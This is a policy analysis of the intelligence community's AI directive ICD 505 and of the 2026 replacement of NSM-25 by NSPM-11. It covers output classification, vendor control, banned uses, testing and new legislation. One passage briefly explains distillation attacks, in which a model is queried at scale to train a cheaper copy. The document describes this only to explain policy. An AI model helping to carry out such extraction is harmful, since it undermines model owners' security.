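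**Notices.** Agencies should tell anyone who receives IC data if AI produced or "substantially influenced" it, for instance with a watermark. This rule covers more than the Framework's ban, which applied only to reports based solely on AI. It also has wider exceptions, since an agency may omit the notice to protect operations, security, or its sources and methods.

Most of the directive does not apply to an AI tool that is free to the public, provided that the agency uses it lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else, and that no agency has modified it. For example, an analyst who uses a free chatbot to summarise a foreign newspaper does not have to put the chatbot in the registry or arrange an audit. Section D.5.b still applies, so the analyst cannot use the chatbot for anything the Framework prohibits. If the agency buys a version with special terms, the whole directive applies.

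Agencies also had to warn other agencies, through the IC's Chief AI Officer, of changes to their AI that could seriously disrupt the others' work, with at least 30 days' notice for planned changes. For example, an update that improves a translation model for its owner could break another agency's system that depends on it.

### Classifying what a model produces

A model can absorb classified data during training and repeat it later, sometimes in answer to an unrelated question. ICD 505 therefore requires each agency's Chief AI Officer to decide whether a model has a "reasonable potential" to leak or reconstruct the classified data it has taken in. If it does, its output by default carries the highest classification and the most restrictive handling marks found in that data.

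An agency might train a model on 10,000 Secret reports that it may share with Britain and one Top Secret report that it may not share with any foreigner. If the Chief AI Officer finds that the model could reproduce passages from any of them, everything the model writes takes the marking of the most sensitive report by default. When an analyst asks the model to summarise shipping at a foreign port for a British colleague, the default marking is therefore Top Secret, with no release to foreigners, even if every fact in the answer comes from newspapers.

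The analyst can apply a lower marking if established classification guidance supports it. If the Chief AI Officer had instead found no reasonable potential for a leak, the agency would classify the summary as it would a similar one written without AI. The rule is cautious because an analyst reading an answer cannot easily tell which training document it came from. But it may leave useful material too highly classified to share, although ODNI wanted AI to work across agencies and with allies. An agency could avoid the problem by keeping separate models for different classification levels, but it would then have to run several systems, each with less information.

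Much depends on the first judgment, and two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. ODNI told the IC's Chief AI Officer to develop guidelines for that judgment and to settle disagreements about it.

### How NSM-25 outlived Executive Order 14110

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, in which Biden had commissioned NSM-25. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists that order among dozens of Biden's actions to be revoked, but it does not list NSM-25. NSM-25 remained in force because Biden had signed it as a separate presidential order.

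Trump did, however, put NSM-25 under review. Section 3(c) of the same order required the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum issued between 20 January 2021 and 20 January 2025 and recommend within 45 days, by 6 March 2025, which ones to rescind. Three days after that order, section 5(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required a second review, covering all actions taken under Executive Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of their own actions that officials found to obstruct American dominance in AI. This review could cover both NSM-25 itself and the rules agencies had written because of it. Neither order suspended NSM-25 during the reviews, and Trump did not formally withdraw it until June 2026.

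A memorandum can remain in force without agencies carrying it out. Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that a president could informally direct agencies to stop or change their work on NSM-25 before issuing a formal decision. Shaw expected the provisions on bias to be dropped first and those on foreign threats to survive, since both parties wanted to protect American technology from China.

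ODNI's changes to ICD 505 are better evidence of how it treated the memorandum. After Trump took office, ODNI made what it called "technical amendments" to align the directive with three of his orders, including Executive Order 14148. The amended version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drops every role for the IC's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. That official had been responsible for helping to reduce bias in AI and ensuring that it complied with laws on discrimination and accessibility.

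The amended directive keeps the substance of the bias rules. It still prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias and describes reducing unintended bias as critical to wider use of AI. It also keeps the references to NSM-25 and the Framework, and still requires the IC's risk framework to incorporate their restrictions. ODNI left in a reference to Chief AI Officers appointed under Executive Order 14110, although one of the orders that prompted the amendments had revoked that order. This may be an oversight, which is a reason not to read too much into the survival of the other references. But officials reviewed the directive for conflicts with the new president's orders and did not remove NSM-25's requirements.

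Before the June 2026 rescission, ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included ICD 505 and carried a notice that all IC policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

### The duty that Congress imposed

ODNI would have needed an AI policy even without NSM-25, because 50 U.S.C. 3334m requires the DNI to set policies for how the IC acquires, develops and uses AI. ICD 505 cites the statute as a source of authority. Congress passed the original version in December 2022 and a year later added a list of required policies and a deadline of 22 December 2024, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. The list includes a shared vocabulary, minimum guidelines for evaluating models, and documentation rules for products from outside suppliers and for synthetic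 training data. The DNI must review the policies every year.

Haines signed ICD 505 twenty-six days after the deadline. The directive defines AI but lacks the required wider vocabulary, and it leaves the required standards on synthetic data for the IC's Chief Data Officer to write. ODNI may have met these requirements in other documents, including classified ones.

Congress amended the statute on 18 December 2025, while NSM-25 was still in force. The IC's Chief AI Officer must now set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common tasks such as translation and recognising objects in images. The standards must cover safety, fairness and lawfulness as well as performance. Congress specified that the new provisions do not authorise intelligence officers to make a supplier alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

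The DNI must also ensure that the IC's policies apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models hosted in classified environments. The amendment makes it harder for an agency to argue that a free model, downloaded and run unmodified on a classified network, meets all four conditions of ICD 505's exemption for free tools.

Section 6602 of the same act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), gives the IC's Chief Information Officer a year to identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse. Agencies must then adopt policies to promote sharing their code and model weights, as far as protecting sources and methods allows. The interim guidance had left such sharing to separate legal review for models trained on an agency's own intelligence. According to PolicyRisk, Section 6604 gave the DNI 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to develop standards for removing the Chinese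 AI application DeepSeek from the IC's national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes.

On 26 March 2026 ODNI, then led by Tulsi Gabbard, announced that it was developing "the policy framework, governance, and standards" to speed up the adoption of AI. The announcement was part of ODNI's summary of a year's work on technology, *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026). Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) cited an unnamed official who said ODNI was also working to align systems and policies with the Defense Department. ODNI did not mention ICD 505 or NSM-25 in the release, so it is unclear whether the new framework would carry out the directive, add to it or replace it.

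### Which tasks left a public trace

ICD 505 is the clearest public evidence that ODNI carried out one of its tasks in NSM-25, which was to issue AI guidance. Four other tasks are harder to track, partly because ODNI had to publish the results of only one.

The public evidence on the review of intelligence priorities includes a January 2025 forecast by Shaw, who thought the White House would probably complete the recommendations before Trump's inauguration and that they would help shape the new administration's priorities. According to the March 2026 release, Gabbard had directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a part of ODNI, to combat foreign intelligence actors seeking to mount cyberattacks. That directive overlaps with the review's purpose, but ODNI did not link it to the review or to AI companies.

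Descriptions of the supply chain task written when the memorandum was signed, such as the law firm Mayer Brown's (2024), cover only the assignment. ODNI's March 2026 summary does not mention a list of critical nodes. A public list of the weakest points in the supply chain would help an attacker, so ODNI had good reason to keep any finished version secret.

The Framework required the DNI to publish a yearly count of waivers. ICD 505 gave the IC's Chief AI Officer the information needed to compile that count, through the three-day reports, but contains no instruction to publish it. Neither the directive nor the March 2026 release gives a figure, so outsiders cannot tell how many waivers the agencies granted, if any.

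ODNI could have delivered its July 2025 report to the president on time without the public knowing. The March 2026 release does not mention the report. The second report would have been due in July 2026, the month after Trump rescinded the memorandum.

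## How the June 2026 memorandum replaced it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It covers the Defense Department (which it calls the Department of War), the IC, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance".

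The White House did not define "associated guidance". The Framework is the clearest candidate because the Biden White House issued it alongside NSM-25. Trump included no transitional provision, so the Framework's bans and safeguards lost their presidential backing that day, 90 days before the deadline for new rules. OMB's rules for civilian agencies could not replace them because they exclude national security systems.

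### The four pillars

Trump organised the new policy around adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under adaptation, they should use commercial or open-source products, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules those out.

Assurance requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable (agencies can shape its behaviour towards set objectives) and controllable (they can monitor and correct it). Agencies must also make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads are responsible for the lawful use of AI.

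The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, so whether a tool is reliable depends on what the agency requires of it. The watchlist tool described earlier, which catches 99 percent of terrorists but flags about 100,000 innocent people, is reliable if the agency's specification covers only the share of terrorists caught. The Framework also required an impact assessment and a bias check, which NSPM-11 does not require.

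### The two memoranda compared

| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI threats | Review of intelligence priorities and a list of weak points in the supply chain, both about threats to American AI (3.2(b)) | Priority for intelligence on foreign AI itself (4(e)) |
| Protection of AI companies | Better intelligence on threats to the sector; scrutiny of foreign investors' access to model weights | Security partnerships with willing companies (4(c)) |
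| Procurement | Recommendations on government-wide purchasing rules (4.1(e)) | Faster purchasing from several vendors (4(a)); termination of some contracts (3(b)) |
| Testing | Voluntary tests by the civilian AI Safety Institute; classified tests by the NSA and Energy Department; agencies' own tests of high-impact uses | Standard methods from the NSA and ODNI (5(f)); a national security test range (4(b)) |
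| Governance | The Framework, which department heads turned into guidance | A policy from the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB (3(c)) |
| Prohibited uses | Nine bans | One clause on censorship, ideological bias and surveillance (2(d)) |
| Reporting | Yearly reports to the president; a public count of waivers | Requirements left to the new governance policy (3(c)) |

Section 4(e) changed the focus of ODNI's intelligence work. The public tasks in Biden's memorandum concerned threats to American AI, such as theft by foreign spies. Trump told the DNI to give priority to foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, from chips and data centres to applications and other governments' AI policies. An analyst might study what a Chinese laboratory's newest model can do, which chips it runs on and how the Chinese military uses it. The State Department must write a strategy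 for sharing such findings with allies, and neither its task nor the DNI's has a deadline.

The White House lists a secure supply chain among its aims, but the public text does not require a replacement for the list of critical nodes. The shift towards foreign AI may be smaller than it appears, because NSM-25's classified annex already covered adversaries' use of AI.

Section 4(c) covers theft of American models and gave ODNI, the Defense and Energy departments and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, run joint exercises that attack a company's systems to find weaknesses, and help secure data centres. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the FBI and ODNI were to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies.

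Trump specifically mentioned distillation attacks, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Guarding the model's weights does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker needs only access to the service.

The June 2026 memorandum ended the requirement that ODNI and the Defense Department write purchasing recommendations for a council, which only had to consider them. It gave both of them, along with other departments that have intelligence agencies, 120 days to change their own processes. Under section 4(f), ODNI also had to help start exchanges where agencies can share data and models across separate secure networks.

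The June 2026 memorandum reduced ODNI's role in AI governance. NSM-25 had made ODNI responsible for AI guidance across the IC, but section 3(c) of the new memorandum makes OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, responsible for the new policy. They must consult the heads of relevant IC elements. Trump re-established the committee the same month, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

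The policy should match OMB's 2025 rules for civilian agencies, Memorandum M-25-21, as far as appropriate. Those rules still require impact assessments, testing and monitoring for high-impact AI, so many of the Framework's safeguards could return. However, M-25-21 has no list of banned uses comparable to the Framework's.

### From nine bans to one clause

In section 2(d), Trump barred agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must also be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and laws protecting American citizens' privacy.

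The limit on surveillance forbids only what agencies already may not do, a weakness Gavoor also saw in parts of the Framework. The limit on censorship is in one respect broader than the Framework's, which covered only "unlawful" restrictions on speech. The Framework had no ban on ideological bias. Trump had already signed an executive order in July 2025 against federal use of models with such biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. NSPM-11 defines neither censorship nor ideological bias.

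Most of the specific bans have no equivalent in the June 2026 memorandum. Any limits must now come from other laws or an agency's own policies if it wants to use software to read a detainee's emotions during questioning, guess a traveller's religion from a photograph, rule on asylum claims, or produce untested estimates of civilian casualties.

The public text also doesn't mention keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed to that two years before the Framework, so the review is hard to count as guidance "associated" with NSM-25. But a new administration can change such a policy.

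NSPM-11 indirectly gives some support to human control by defining the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". It also requires the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons to ensure that AI respects that chain. But this language does not clearly forbid automating a step in the chain, because a commander can remain accountable for a step that a machine carries out. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would ban using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, according to PolicyRisk.

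### Control over vendors

The memorandum's provisions on vendors followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the dispute in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He writes that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to Nguyen, the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing use for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

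Nguyen argues that under the memorandum, the government controls a system once an agency has deployed it, and the vendor may not switch it off. The memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use.

Section 3(b) enforces the rule by requiring the DNI, for the IC's own systems, to direct agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the four pillars. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, notes that agencies may terminate for default or for convenience. A contractor defaults when it fails to meet its obligations. The government can terminate for convenience even when the contractor is not at fault, but it usually pays for work already done.

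The rule also covers subcontractors, so a software firm could not avoid it by building an excluded company's model into its own product. Agency heads may set up a process for exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. They must personally report each exception to two senior White House aides within 30 days.

The conduct that would trigger termination is less clear. A remote switch that lets a vendor shut down a military system plainly conflicts with the assurance pillar. A contract term forbidding mass surveillance does not physically prevent it, yet the Pentagon fought over such a term. A model trained to refuse certain requests falls between these cases. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that a single disagreement would not be enough.

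The White House also said that NSM-25 had "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies", but did not name a vendor or a provision. NSM-25 gives this claim limited support. Section 4.1(e) sought wider competition, but section 4.1(k) called for consolidated procurement, which may lead agencies to rely on fewer suppliers.

The timing also weakens the charge. NSM-25 was in force for about 19 months, fewer than three of them under Biden. In May 2026, while the memorandum still applied, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. The memorandum did not require agencies to depend on one supplier, though they may well have depended too heavily on one.

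### What could survive of ICD 505

Trump did not name ICD 505 in NSPM-11. ODNI based ICD 505 on the National Security Act of 1947, the statute on AI in the IC, and Executive Order 12333. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not list NSM-25 among its authorities, although a later paragraph describes the directive as advancing that memorandum's goals.

Section 3(e) of NSPM-11 also requires intelligence agencies to update their policies once the new guidance appears. That requirement would make little sense if section 3(f) had already cancelled all of those policies, so the directive as a whole probably survived.

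The restrictions ICD 505 took from the Framework are less secure because it incorporates them by reference to NSM-25 and the Framework. One could argue that ODNI adopted them under its own authority, so they bind the agencies until ODNI removes them. A building contract can similarly keep using a technical standard after the standard's publisher withdraws it.

The opposing argument is that the directive refers to documents that are no longer in force, so it has nothing to incorporate. It would also be awkward for the DNI, who answers to the president, to enforce limits the president has just withdrawn. Courts are unlikely to settle the question because outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce an internal directive of this kind.

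If the IC's Chief AI Officer had already written the nine bans into the IC's risk framework, they could still apply as the IC's own rules until someone revised them.

Other parts of ICD 505, such as the model registry, the audits and the classification rule for AI output, never relied on the Framework. ODNI also requires that staff be able to challenge and reject an AI system's findings, that people remain accountable for decisions, and that agencies, where appropriate, accept anonymous complaints about misuse.

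Some duties would remain even if ODNI withdrew the directive. The statute reproduced by PolicyRisk requires each agency to have a Chief AI Officer and the IC's AI policies to be consistent with ODNI's 2020 ethics principles "or any successor guidance". A related December 2025 provision requires agency heads to evaluate their AI for safety, fairness and lawfulness, among other things. But ODNI could rewrite the principles, and the statute contains none of the Framework's nine bans.

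The text of ICD 505 on ODNI's archive site still cites NSM-25 and does not mention NSPM-11. The Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives marks some guidance as rescinded, but not ICD 505. This is weak evidence that ICD 505 has not been rescinded, because the list may not be current.

### Continuity or retreat

EPIC argued that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. It also objected to the memorandum's references to "American citizens" because constitutional and privacy protections cover other US persons too. The memorandum cannot narrow those protections, but its wording could mislead officials about whom they cover.

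Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change". Horowitz thinks the emphasis on human responsibility matches what experts from both parties have long recommended and what NSM-25 contained. Horowitz also told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced an update to its autonomous weapons directive.

This is persuasive on broad aims, since both presidents wanted faster adoption, better protection of American technology and people accountable for how agencies use AI. It is less persuasive on safeguards, where NSPM-11 replaced detailed requirements with a promise of later policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Horowitz also questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

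According to Nguyen, Trump's memorandum put assurance inside the national security agencies and made it a condition of contracts, whereas Biden had relied on a civilian standards body and voluntary tests. Nguyen therefore sees it as neither deregulation nor simple acceleration. The new test range, standard methods and security rules would help the government trust technology it cannot build itself.

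The contrast is less sharp than Nguyen suggests, because NSM-25 already gave classified testing to the NSA and the Energy Department, and the civilian institute was still testing models in June 2026. A stronger testing system would not address EPIC's complaint, because a model can pass every test of reliability and security and still be used for a purpose that the Framework would have banned.

### Deadlines and legislation, June to December 2026

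The governance policy, the classified annex and the revised autonomous weapons directive were all due on 3 September 2026. Neither the governance policy nor the revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The White House could have issued the annex without announcing it. Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policymaking, had told Breaking Defense that 90 days was tight but feasible for modest changes to the directive.

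If the governance policy is late, it may delay other work, because agencies don't have to update their own rules until the new guidance appears. Until then, an intelligence agency could reasonably keep following ICD 505 but be unsure whether the Framework's restrictions still apply.

ODNI's shared tasks due on 3 October included a security strategy, standard testing methods and a training curriculum, along with the purchasing changes, company partnerships and data exchanges. The White House set no date for publishing the strategy, methods or curriculum. Its officials had to review the strategy and methods first, some of the methods may be classified, and agencies can teach a curriculum without releasing it.

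In October the NSA (2026) announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center and other agencies had issued advice on preparing for and managing incidents involving advanced AI. NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its public orders. The definition may be meant for the classified annex.

Congress had written some requirements into law before the rescission. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. One created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. Another required a standard way to assess the models the Defense Department uses. These cover the department's nine intelligence organisations as well as the armed forces, but they are mainly instructions to write policy.

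The 2027 bill would go further. Besides the nuclear provision, it would require rules on testing, verification and human oversight before the Pentagon prototypes, develops or fields weapons that use AI, according to PolicyRisk. Nguyen wanted Congress to use such legislation to also codify the memorandum's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covered the bill's progress through committee in July. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited it by its bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that it had not yet become law.
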